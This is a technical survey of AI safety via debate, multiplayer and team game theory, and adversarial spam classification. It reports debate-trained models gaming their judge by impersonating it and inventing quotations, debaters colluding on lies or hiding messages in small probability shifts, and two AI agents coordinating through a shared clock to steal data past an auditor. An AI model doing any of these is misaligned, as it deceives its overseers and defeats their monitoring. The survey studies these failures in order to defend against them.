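Models trained with a judge can exploit the judge's mistakes, and these are hardest to prevent when the question is too difficult for the judge to answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second AI system to help the judge. The two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system said the most useful true things, and training rewards each debater only for winning.

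Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither can change the judge's mind. The judge hears only one of many possible lines of argument, but if both debaters chose their strongest points, that line is evidence about all the others. Similarly, one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which opening move was better.

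The two debaters, Alice and Bob, can each choose any answer, including the same one. Since Bob wins by exposing an error in Alice's answer, she does best to give one without errors, and so does he. This works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. They also considered rewarding both debaters for being honest, but a judge can't check honesty directly, so the debaters could collude on lies that sound consistent. In a zero-sum game, one of them could gain by breaking any such deal.

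### Checking one path

Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16, when there are actually six. The judge can add, and can check whether a single number is prime, but has no time to check all sixteen. Alice has to say how many of her seven primes are in each half of the range, and Bob picks a half where her count is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left, which the judge can check.

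| Range | Alice's claim | True count | How Alice splits her claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. However she split her false total, at least one half would have been false. If she had said six, Bob would have had no false claim to attack. A debate over the number of primes up to a billion would need only about 30 rounds.

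A judge working alone can settle only questions it can answer quickly. If one AI system supplies evidence, the judge can settle questions in NP, the class where every "yes" has evidence that is quick to check. Debate extends this to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the question, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge for which optimal play by the debaters gives the right answer. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes.

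In a *prover-verifier game*, a single model, the prover, has no opponent and tries to convince a weaker verifier, which usually learns as well. A classic theorem shows that one prover can also reach PSPACE, but the methods behind it require access to the inner workings of the checking procedure. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) think this is implausible for human judgement, because nobody can read the code behind it.

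The first test of debate used a weak judge, a network that recognized handwritten digits from only six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. Irving and colleagues then had two search programs that could see the whole image take turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The true digit won 88.9% of the time. Its win rate fell to 74.4% when the program arguing for a false digit did not have to name it in advance, so committing to a claim is an important part of the method.

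### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters have limited computing power, and Bob may know that Alice is wrong without being able to find the error. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that she is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. She splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. To find a range that does, Bob would have to factor the number, which could take far too long. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it came up in experiments.

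*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by having the debaters write out the whole argument in steps a human could judge. The debater with the right answer can then win with limited computing power. But for a large piece of software, Alice would have to explain how and why every part works, which gives up much of the benefit of checking only one path.

### Prover-estimator debate

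Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require Bob to find the error. He only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true:

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's probability.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
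3. Bob gives probabilities for which subclaims are true.
4. A random draw from these probabilities decides which subclaims count as true, and this determines whether the original claim does. If Alice said "too low", she earns 1 (for true) or 0 (for false) minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she earns the negative of that. Bob loses whatever she earns.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

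Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can do better than guess which. Bob says that one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Because the error is hidden from Alice as well as Bob, she can't expect to gain by picking a subclaim and saying that 90% is too low. She would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero.

But Bob could say the same about a correct argument with ten necessary steps. He would be completely wrong about the conclusion but only 10 percentage points off on each step. The protocol therefore needs *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For ten necessary steps, ρ is 10. If the conclusion instead depends on what most of 99 studies found, and 66 support it, at least 17 of those must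 be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 support it, one error is enough and ρ is 50.

If Alice has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by playing honestly in a debate with d levels of subclaims, however strong Bob is. Whatever strategy she uses, some Bob with somewhat more computing power can limit her average reward to about that amount times the fraction of questions she answers correctly. So if Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then plays a best response, she answers nearly all questions correctly at equilibrium. If she has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her answer even if it is right.

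The guarantee has practical limits. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the minimum reward for honesty is only 1/4,096, which may be hard to detect in training. The bound on Bob's computing power also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found an error in the main theorem of the paper's first version, from 2025, and the July 2026 version corrects it by changing the definition of stability.

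### Honesty as a dominant strategy

In October 2026, the same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can win immediately by showing that her argument is more sensitive to errors than an agreed limit ρ. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, and they repeat the process on it until a human judges the last subclaim.

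Bob finds his probabilities with a linear program. He gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and he makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible. That sum is the argument's sensitivity. With 66 studies out of 99 in favour, each of the 66 gets the same weight, 1/17, so he picks one of them uniformly at random. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 are wrong, so he has at least about a 26% chance of picking a wrong one, even without knowing which they are.

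| | Prover-estimator debate | October 2026 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the next subclaim | Alice | Bob, at random |
| Bob's task | Estimate probabilities that Alice can't beat | Measure the argument's sensitivity |
| Equilibrium | Alice commits first and Bob responds | Honesty is the best strategy for each, whatever the other does |
| Guarantee covers | The average over many questions | Every question |

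If Alice's answer is wrong, Bob catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/1,024, so catching her with 99% probability could take about 4,700 repetitions. Checking every subclaim would take far longer, because splitting each claim into 99 parts five times produces 9.5 billion subclaims. Li and colleagues also proved that a protocol of this kind can improve on this by at most a constant factor if it can only obtain human judgements one at a time. Better protocols would have to use further knowledge of how people judge.

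### How much the judge must read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures a debate by the number of bits the judge has to read. Suppose the debate is about the output of a circuit with a million logic gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads 20 bits to identify the gate and three more to check it. The paper applies this method to the judge's own calculation to prove that, for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. These proofs again assume debaters with unlimited computing power. A single bit may also be much easier to judge than a disputed step in a legal or scientific argument.

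In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that future AI systems may know more than people because they have learned more facts, rather than because they compute faster. In their model, the debaters don't know at first which arguments prove what, and must learn this from the judge's verdicts. The paper gives a case in which opposing debaters can be wrong on half of all questions, while debaters who cooperate to learn make at most one mistake. The opposing debaters fail because each tries to win rather than to learn what the verdicts mean.

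Judging errors can multiply. If cooperating debaters would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes in the long run. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that cooperation is usually better, but they are a reason to test whether it is.

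### Experiments with trained debaters

Early experiments gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates about reading passages did not help human judges. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models did help weaker judges when only the debaters could see the passage, and that more persuasive debaters helped more. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found the same year that when debaters had no such advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Also in 2024, Samuel Arnesen and colleagues found that training debaters through self-play made judges more accurate.

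In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics problems. The model played both Alice, who solved each problem, and Bob, who criticized her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. They compared this model with one trained with the same judge but no critic, and with one rewarded according to the correct answers.

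| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Stayed close to its highest level |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

By 60% of the way through training, the model without a critic had learned to insert text impersonating the judge into almost every solution. Training without a critic resembles a prover-verifier game with a fixed verifier, so the result is evidence that an opponent helps. The gain of two percentage points is small, but accuracy also stayed high, which is more useful because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

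The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to between 50 and 150 words. They think debate training will lead to this kind of exploitation unless something restricts the players. When they weakened the judge further, Bob invented quotations and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy nearly back to its level with the stronger judge. In a similar 2026 experiment on easier problems, Wells and colleagues also found that accuracy rose while the critic fooled the judge with false objections.

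According to Kenton and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate with an untrained critic helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That paper also describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, although every game worked less well as the gap grew.

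*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on debate with 507 participants, using little-known scientific and technological topics. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement with debate is encouraging, but the experiment deliberately included many people who started with false beliefs. Guessing would give 50%, so some of the gain could come from judges who gave up a false belief and then guessed.

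Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance. These results matter because developers would probably use AI judges for most training debates, since human time is expensive.

### When the guarantees do not apply

An equilibrium guarantee is useful only if training gets close to equilibrium, and gradient methods may not. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to refute lies, and then start lying again. Kenton and colleagues looked for cycling by playing earlier and later versions against each other, and found no clear sign. A stronger test would be to train a new Bob against a frozen Alice, as was done with the Go programs.

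A biased judge distorts the equilibrium, as in preference games, and a critic may be unable to correct the bias. Bob improved only slowly even when Kenton and colleagues rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. Irving and colleagues suggested using several judges and giving more weight to the better ones. In tests by Carro and colleagues, a weighted vote raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method they tried for combining judges significantly helped AI models. When copies of the same model discussed a case, those in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one.

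*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) analyses debaters that mainly want the judge to choose their answer but also slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. This game is not zero-sum, since both debaters would rather agree on a falsehood than on the truth. If the truth is slightly easier to support, two debaters still tell it, because either could win alone by exposing a shared lie. With three debaters, a lone dissenter loses to the other two, and at equilibrium all three lie. If the truth is slightly harder to support, even two debaters who slightly prefer the judge to be right both lie at equilibrium.

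Debaters can pursue a hidden aim even when the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice reports a probability at each step. The judge has to allow for small errors, such as those below 1/600, so Alice can shift each report slightly up or down to reveal information about something the judge never asked about. Each report reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If her opponent, Bob, is a copy of Alice with the same aim, he has no reason to object, because pointing out such small errors would not win him the debate.

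As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have Bob also check whether Alice's reports lean the same way over many rounds. This leaves less room for hidden messages but gives the judge more work. Alice can also still use other methods, such as choosing which true facts to mention. The result is a mathematical proof of concept, so it doesn't show that trained debaters would do this.

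## Handling three or more players, and teams

The minimax theorem covers two sides that each act as a single player. With three or more players, the payoffs can still add up to zero, but most of the guarantees no longer hold.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl each name heads or tails at the same moment. If one of them differs from the other two, that player pays 1 to each of them. If all three agree, nobody pays. When each player chooses by tossing a fair coin, everyone averages 0 and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone.

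Now suppose Ann and Ben secretly use the same coin toss. Carl matches them half the time and pays 2 the other half, so he loses 1 per round on average whatever he does. If he studies only Ann's choices or only Ben's, they look like fair coin tosses.

Ann and Ben need the secret toss. If they agreed to name heads every time, Carl would notice and name heads too. Suppose instead that they must randomize independently, Ann naming heads with probability p and Ben with probability q, and that Carl knows both probabilities. His expected payoff is 3(p + q) − 4pq − 2 from heads and p + q − 4pq from tails. Let s = p + q. Since pq is at most s²/4, tails earns him at least s(1 − s), which is never negative when s is at most 1. Heads earns him at least (s − 1)(2 − s), which is never negative when s is between 1 and 2. He can therefore always get at least 0, and he gets exactly 0 if Ann and Ben each toss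 a fair coin independently, so his min-max is 0.

If Carl commits first, his best strategy is to toss a fair coin. Ann and Ben can then both name heads, and he loses 1 on average, so his max-min is −1. The two numbers differ even though everyone can use mixed strategies. The minimax theorem fails because the pair's set of strategies is not convex. Ann and Ben can both name heads or both name tails, but they cannot produce an even mixture of the two while acting independently.

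With three or more players, strategies from different equilibria also may not form an equilibrium when combined. It is an equilibrium for all three players to name heads, or for all three to name tails, but if Carl names tails while Ann and Ben name heads, he pays 2. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) gives a similar example in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be far from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but players who each work out a different one will probably not end up evenly spaced.

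### Why "zero-sum" loses its force

The two friends choosing between football and the theatre gain a total of 6 from either outing, so their game is not zero-sum. Suppose a third person, who makes no choices, loses 6 whenever the friends go out together. The payoffs now add up to zero in every case, but the friends still face the same problem.

Adding a dummy player like this makes any game zero-sum. Brown and Sandholm point out that finding an equilibrium of a three-player zero-sum game is therefore at least as hard as finding one of a two-player general-sum game, which makes it PPAD-hard. So with three or more players, knowing that the payoffs add up to zero does not help anyone decide how to play.

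### Sums of two-player games

Zero-sum *polymatrix games* are one class of multiplayer games that is still easy to solve. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour, has to use the same move in all of them, and receives the total payoff. The game is zero-sum if the players' totals add up to zero whatever moves they choose.

The odd-one-out game does not qualify, because Carl's payoff cannot be split into separate games against Ann and Ben. Suppose Carl names heads. He gets 0 when the others both name heads and −2 when they both name tails, for a total of −2. He gets 1 in each of the two cases where they differ, for a total of 2. If his payoff were the sum of two separate games, these totals would be equal.

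Cai, Candogan and colleagues, in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, show that a single linear program finds an equilibrium of any zero-sum polymatrix game. It chooses a mixture for every player and a number wᵢ for each player i, and minimizes

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

subject to wᵢ being at least what player i would earn from each available move against the others' mixtures. Each wᵢ is then at least the player's best-response payoff. The best-response payoffs add up to at least the actual payoffs, whose total is 0. The sum reaches 0 exactly when everyone is already playing a best response, which is an equilibrium. The constraints are linear because a player's payoff adds up terms that each involve only one neighbour. In the odd-one-out game, they would contain products such as pq.

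Low-regret learning works here too, since the players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium. Cai and colleagues give a security example with several evaders and several inspectors. Each evader picks an exit, and each inspector watches one exit in their own area. An evader at an unwatched exit wins 1, and otherwise the inspector responsible for that exit wins 1. The total always equals the number of evaders, so the game counts as zero-sum, even though the separate games between one evader and one inspector do not have constant totals.

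Even this class lacks some benefits of two-player games. In another of Cai and colleagues' examples, Ann can only name heads. She wins 1 from Ben if they match and pays him 1 if they don't. Ben likewise wins 1 from Carl if they match and pays him 1 if they don't. If Ben names tails and Carl names heads, Carl earns 1. If Ben tosses a fair coin and Carl names heads, Carl earns 0 on average. Both are equilibria, so Carl has no single value. His max-min strategy is to toss a fair coin, but no equilibrium includes it, because Ben would respond with tails and Carl would then prefer heads.

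### Teams that can and cannot coordinate

In many multiplayer conflicts, a team with a common payoff faces an opponent. Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, studied teams whose members cannot coordinate their random choices. In a *team-maxmin equilibrium*, the members choose independent mixtures that maximize the team's payoff against a best-responding opponent. The opponent always has a strategy that forms a Nash equilibrium with these mixtures, and no Nash equilibrium gives the team a higher payoff. For Ann and Ben, the team-maxmin payoff is 0.

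In the correlated version, the members secretly agree on a list of joint plans and draw one at random before play starts. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, compares this to choosing one of several envelopes, each with instructions for every member. The team acts as one player with a larger set of moves, so the minimax theorem applies again. Ann and Ben's payoff rises to 1.

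In Farina's example, two teammates and an opponent each turn a penny to heads or tails, and the team wins 1 if all three match. The teammates can guarantee only 1/4 on average if they choose independently, but 1/2 if they base their choices on a shared coin toss.

If a team's members can also talk privately during play, they are effectively a single player. For this reason, Brown and Sandholm treat the video game Dota 2, which has two teams of five, as a two-player game.

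Larger teams can lose close to the maximum payoff each round if their members randomize independently. *The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2017) describes a game in which each team tries to have all its members name the same side of a coin. If only one team succeeds, it wins 1. If both succeed, they play matching pennies, and if neither does, both get 0. A team whose members share a coin toss can guarantee an average payoff of 0. Ten members tossing separate fair coins all agree only once in 512 rounds on average, so a team that commits to this strategy loses an average of 0.998 per round to a best-responding opponent. Schulman and Vazirani prove that no game with teams of this size and two moves per player has a larger gap between a team's payoffs from committing first and committing last, relative to the game's largest payoff.

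### Which of these problems are easy

The table shows how hard it is to find each kind of solution. "Vs." separates the two sides. A rough answer is within ε of a solution, and finding one counts as easy if it takes time polynomial in 1/ε.

| Game and solution | Players | Class | Rough answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, Nash | 1 vs. 1 | P | Easy |
| Zero-sum polymatrix, Nash | Any number | P | Easy |
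| Zero-sum without further structure, Nash | 3 or more | PPAD-hard | Hard |
| Team against one opponent, Nash | 2 or more vs. 1 | CLS-complete | Easy |
| Two teams, Nash | 2 or more vs. 2 or more | PPAD-complete | Hard |
| Two identical teams, same strategies on both sides | 3 vs. 3 | PPAD-complete | Hard |
| Team against one opponent, team-maxmin | 2 or more vs. 1 | FNP-hard | Hard |

P is the class of problems with polynomial-time algorithms, and FNP-hard means at least as hard as finding a solution to any problem in NP. CLS is a class inside PPAD. A fixed-point argument and a local search argument each guarantee that problems in CLS have a solution, as Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan (2024) explain in *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries*. Researchers don't expect a CLS-complete problem to have an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially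 with the number of correct digits.

Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games*, found a method for approximating a Nash equilibrium between a team and one opponent. Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals (2026), in *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games*, extended it to several opponents who act independently, such as poachers in a park that a team of rangers patrols. It repeats these steps:

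1. Each opponent picks a best response to the team's current mixtures.
2. Each team member takes a small gradient step against those responses.
3. A linear program looks for mixtures for the opponents that leave no team member wanting to change.
4. If the result is within ε of an equilibrium, the method stops.

The third step is necessary because a best response is usually a single move, and the team would want to react to it. The bound on the number of rounds grows as 1/ε⁴, so each further digit of accuracy multiplies it by 10,000. *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) adapts the single-opponent method to games with many states. The amount of computation depends on the total number of moves available to the members, not on the number of combinations. For ten members with ten moves each, that is 100 instead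 of 10 billion.

A Nash equilibrium may be a poor result for the team. If two members earn 10 when both choose A, 1 when both choose B and nothing otherwise, both choosing B is an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone. The team-maxmin equilibrium rules out this outcome, but it is much harder to find.

In *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025) proved that finding an equilibrium is CLS-complete even with two teammates against one opponent. They also proved a hardness result for three against three that matters for self-play. If both sides start alike and follow the same learning rule, their strategies stay identical, and such training cannot reach an equilibrium quickly in every game unless PPAD problems can be solved efficiently.

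In June 2026, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues proved in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* that a game between two teams of two is already as hard to solve as a general-sum game. This holds even if the payoffs are sums of two-player games, because teammates' shared interests mean the whole game is not a zero-sum polymatrix game. It is still unknown whether getting within a fixed error, such as 1% of the largest payoff, is also hard.

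The correlated version can be solved as a linear program when everyone moves once and the team is small. In games with several turns, it is NP-hard because team members see different things and their plans must cover every combination. Efficient algorithms exist if the members' information differs only a little.

### Six-player poker

Brown and Sandholm designed Pluribus, their program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, to beat strong humans consistently rather than to play an equilibrium strategy. They argued that even a perfectly computed equilibrium strategy might be a poor choice with six players.

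Pluribus learned a blueprint by playing against copies of itself with a version of counterfactual regret minimization. This took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices of the time. During play, it searched for a better strategy for the current situation. Where the search stopped, it let each player choose among four ways of continuing: the blueprint, or one of three versions of it that leaned toward folding, calling or raising, so a plan that worked against only one of these would score poorly.

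| Table | Hands | Pluribus's average win, in big blinds per 100 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five professionals | 10,000 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Five copies of Pluribus, one professional | 10,000 | 3.2 | 1.5 |

A big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes. Every professional had won more than $1 million at poker. Brown and Sandholm call the first figure a very high win rate. The standard errors are large, so the results are good evidence that Pluribus was winning but only a rough estimate of its margin.

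Low regret still gives a guarantee with six players, but a weaker one. Over the training rounds, each copy does about as well as the best fixed strategy would have done against what the other copies played, but it may do worse against different opponents. In the odd-one-out game, three copies could all learn to name heads and have no regret. If one of them then played against two players who had learned to name tails, it would lose 2 every round.

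Pluribus's success at poker shows that self-play with search can produce superhuman play in a large multiplayer game, even without a convergence guarantee. The hardness results concern the worst games in a class, so they don't rule out success in easier games such as poker.

The experiment did not test collusion. Pluribus does not adapt to its opponents or have information about who they are, so its five copies could not deliberately work together against the human. The results may not apply to copies trained to maximize their combined winnings.

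### Two peasants against a landlord

Dou dizhu, one of the most popular card games in China, requires teamwork. One player, the landlord, starts with more cards and plays alone against two peasants. The first player to get rid of all their cards wins for their side. The peasants cannot see each other's hands and can signal only through the cards they play. There are more than 3 × 10²⁴ possible deals.

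Sokota and colleagues applied the methods behind their Stratego program, Ataraxos, to the card game Dou Dizhu. In their tests, one program played the landlord and the other played both peasants, with each peasant deciding separately. Ataraxos beat the previous best program, PerfectDou, and the earlier DouZero by statistically significant margins. The same methods also set new records in Hanabi, a purely cooperative card game, for every number of players from two to five.

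These results show that regularized self-play can learn teamwork as well as competition. But the same program played both peasants, so each had a familiar partner. Playing well with an unfamiliar partner is a different problem, because two teams can develop signals that work equally well within each team but fail when their players are mixed. The opponents were also existing programs rather than programs trained to find its weaknesses.

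### When opponents work together

In the odd-one-out game, tossing a fair coin protects Carl against any one opponent. If Ben tosses his own fair coin, Carl averages 0 whatever Ann does. But if Ann and Ben share a toss, Carl loses 1 per round on average. A defence that passes every test against a single attacker can therefore fail against two who coordinate, just as a debate can fail if the debaters agree on a lie.

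Suppose an auditor can watch one of two servers each day, and two AI agents can steal data only if both work on the unwatched server. This is Farina's game with the pennies under different labels. If the agents randomize independently, an auditor that learns their habits can limit their chance of success to 25%. If they share a random choice, they succeed half the time, and no auditing schedule can reduce that. A developer who assumed the agents were independent would then underestimate the risk by half.

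Blocking messages between the agents may not stop them from coordinating. Farina notes that team members who share a signal, such as a clock, can coordinate without communicating by using the time to seed the same random number generator. Two copies of one model that see the same date could do this too.

Each agent's record looks random on its own, so the auditor has to compare the agents' choices. Two independent fair coins match 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. Partial coordination is harder to spot. If Ann and Ben match 60% of the time instead of 50%, Carl loses 0.2 per round, but he needs roughly 100 rounds to distinguish the difference from chance.

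Another option is to change the payoffs so that they come from separate two-player games, which makes the whole a polymatrix game. A player's expected payoff then depends on each opponent's probabilities but not on whether the opponents' choices are correlated. For example, if Carl played matching pennies separately with Ann and Ben and chose by tossing a fair coin, he would average 0 in both games even if Ann and Ben coordinated their choices. If a developer cannot separate the interactions this way, the safe assumption is that the opposing agents act as a single opponent that can choose any combination of their moves.

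## Modelling attackers who weigh costs against gains

Treating several attackers as one opponent is cautious, and assuming that this opponent only wants to do damage is even more cautious. Spammers and thieves usually want money, so they have little reason to launch an attack that costs more than it brings in. A defender who takes this into account can sometimes do better than one who plans for the worst case, but can also do much worse.

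Suppose there are two routes into a system and the defender can close only one.

| Route | Defender's loss from an attack | Attacker's gain | Attacker's cost | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 5 | 25 |

A worst-case planner considers only the defender's losses and closes A. The attacker then uses B, and the defender loses 40. If the defender closes B instead, using A would lose the attacker money, so the attacker stays out and the defender loses nothing. But if A is really worth 35 to the attacker, the attacker will use it when B is closed, and the defender will lose 100.

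This game is not zero-sum, because both sides prefer no attack to an attack on A. Closing B relies on that shared preference. The defender then loses nothing as long as attacking A is unprofitable, so they need to know whether the attacker's gain from A exceeds 30. Closing A limits the loss to 40 whatever the attacker wants, and the defender needs to know only their own losses. If an open B is certain to be attacked, closing B gives a lower average loss when the probability that attacking A is profitable is below 40%.

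Both plans work better if the attacker can't see which route is closed. Suppose an attacker who pays to attack the closed route gains nothing. A worst-case planner who closes A five times in seven then loses at most 29 on average. A defender who closes B slightly more than five times in six makes B unprofitable and raises the gain above which A is worth attacking from 30 to about 36.

### Putting a price on disguise

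*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) applies cost-benefit reasoning to spam. The filter maximizes its operator's expected utility. In the tests, each correct decision was worth 1, each spam message let through −1, and each legitimate message blocked −10 or worse. The spammer maximizes the gain from delivered spam minus the cost of changing messages. If each delivered message brings a gain of 20 and each added word costs 1, the spammer can justify adding up to about 20 words to get a message through.

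For each incoming message, the filter estimates the probability that a spammer would have produced it as the lowest-cost disguise for some other spam. On one set of emails, a standard filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the spammer adapted. After the spammer adapted, the standard filter missed all 481 and the new filter missed 93. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the standard filter missed 408 after adaptation and the new filter missed 164.

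These results depend on predicting the spammer's behaviour correctly. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew the other's costs and gains, and their simulated spammer followed exactly the strategy the filter expected. When both sides kept adapting, their strategies never stabilised. Innocent words that the spammer added became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them until they looked innocent again.

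Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. Their attacker can only send test messages and see which get through. The attacker wants a message that passes and differs from their ideal spam message in as few words as possible. They start with a legitimate email and repeatedly remove one difference, or replace two differences with one, as long as the result still passes. If the filter adds up a weight for each word, the final message has at most twice the minimum number of differences.

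Against one filter trained on Hotmail messages, disguising a message took a median of 23 changes and 261,000 test messages. With a list of 1,000 common words instead of 23,000, it took 34 changes but only 25,000 test messages. These medians exclude attempts that never got started, which made up about one in six across the larger and smaller lists combined. Lowd and Meek's model doesn't count test messages against the attacker, but a real attacker might find them a burden, so a defender can also make attacks harder by limiting them.

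### Filters and senders with separate aims

In the *prediction games* of Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, the filter and the senders choose at the same time. Each side minimizes its own total:

- **Filter:** average classification loss on the altered messages + ρ₁ × (half the squared length of the filter's weights)
- **Senders:** average loss from messages that look like spam + ρ₂ × (half the average squared distance they move their messages)

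Some senders are legitimate, so both players want the same result on legitimate mail. Assuming that senders want to do as much damage as possible would be, in the paper's words, "overly pessimistic".

If all messages count equally and the filter uses logistic regression, the game has exactly one equilibrium whenever ρ₁ρ₂ is at least 1, so the players can't aim for different equilibria, as the two friends planning an outing could. The proof replaces a flawed one in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009). In tests, the method still found a single equilibrium when ρ₁ρ₂ was a quarter of the required minimum, but not always when it was smaller.

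The table shows results on an email provider's data, using the F-measure, which combines the share of spam caught with the share of flagged messages that are spam.

| Filter | Senders do not adapt | Senders play their equilibrium strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.957 | 0.912 |
| Equilibrium filter | 0.924 | 0.925 |

The equilibrium filter loses 0.033 if the senders don't adapt and gains 0.013 if they do, so it is better on average only if they are more than about 72% likely to adapt. On mail from mailing lists, it loses 0.003 and gains 0.018, so a 15% chance that they adapt is enough.

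Brückner and colleagues also tested filters on real mail that arrived after the training data. The equilibrium filters won more comparisons than they lost, both against ordinary filters and against a worst-case filter designed to withstand the removal of up to 25 words from each spam message. This is good evidence that modelling the senders' own aims helps. But ρ₂, which sets the penalty for changing a message, was hard to estimate, because varying it had almost no effect on the results for recent mail.

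### When the "attacker" is an honest applicant

People also change their behaviour to get a job, a loan or a school place, and many of them deserve it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game in which a "Jury" publishes a classifier and a "Contestant" can then change its features in response. The Jury maximizes the probability that its decision is right for the Contestant's original features. The Contestant maximizes the decision, +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, minus the cost of any changes. A Contestant facing rejection therefore changes its features if it can gain acceptance at a cost of less than 2.

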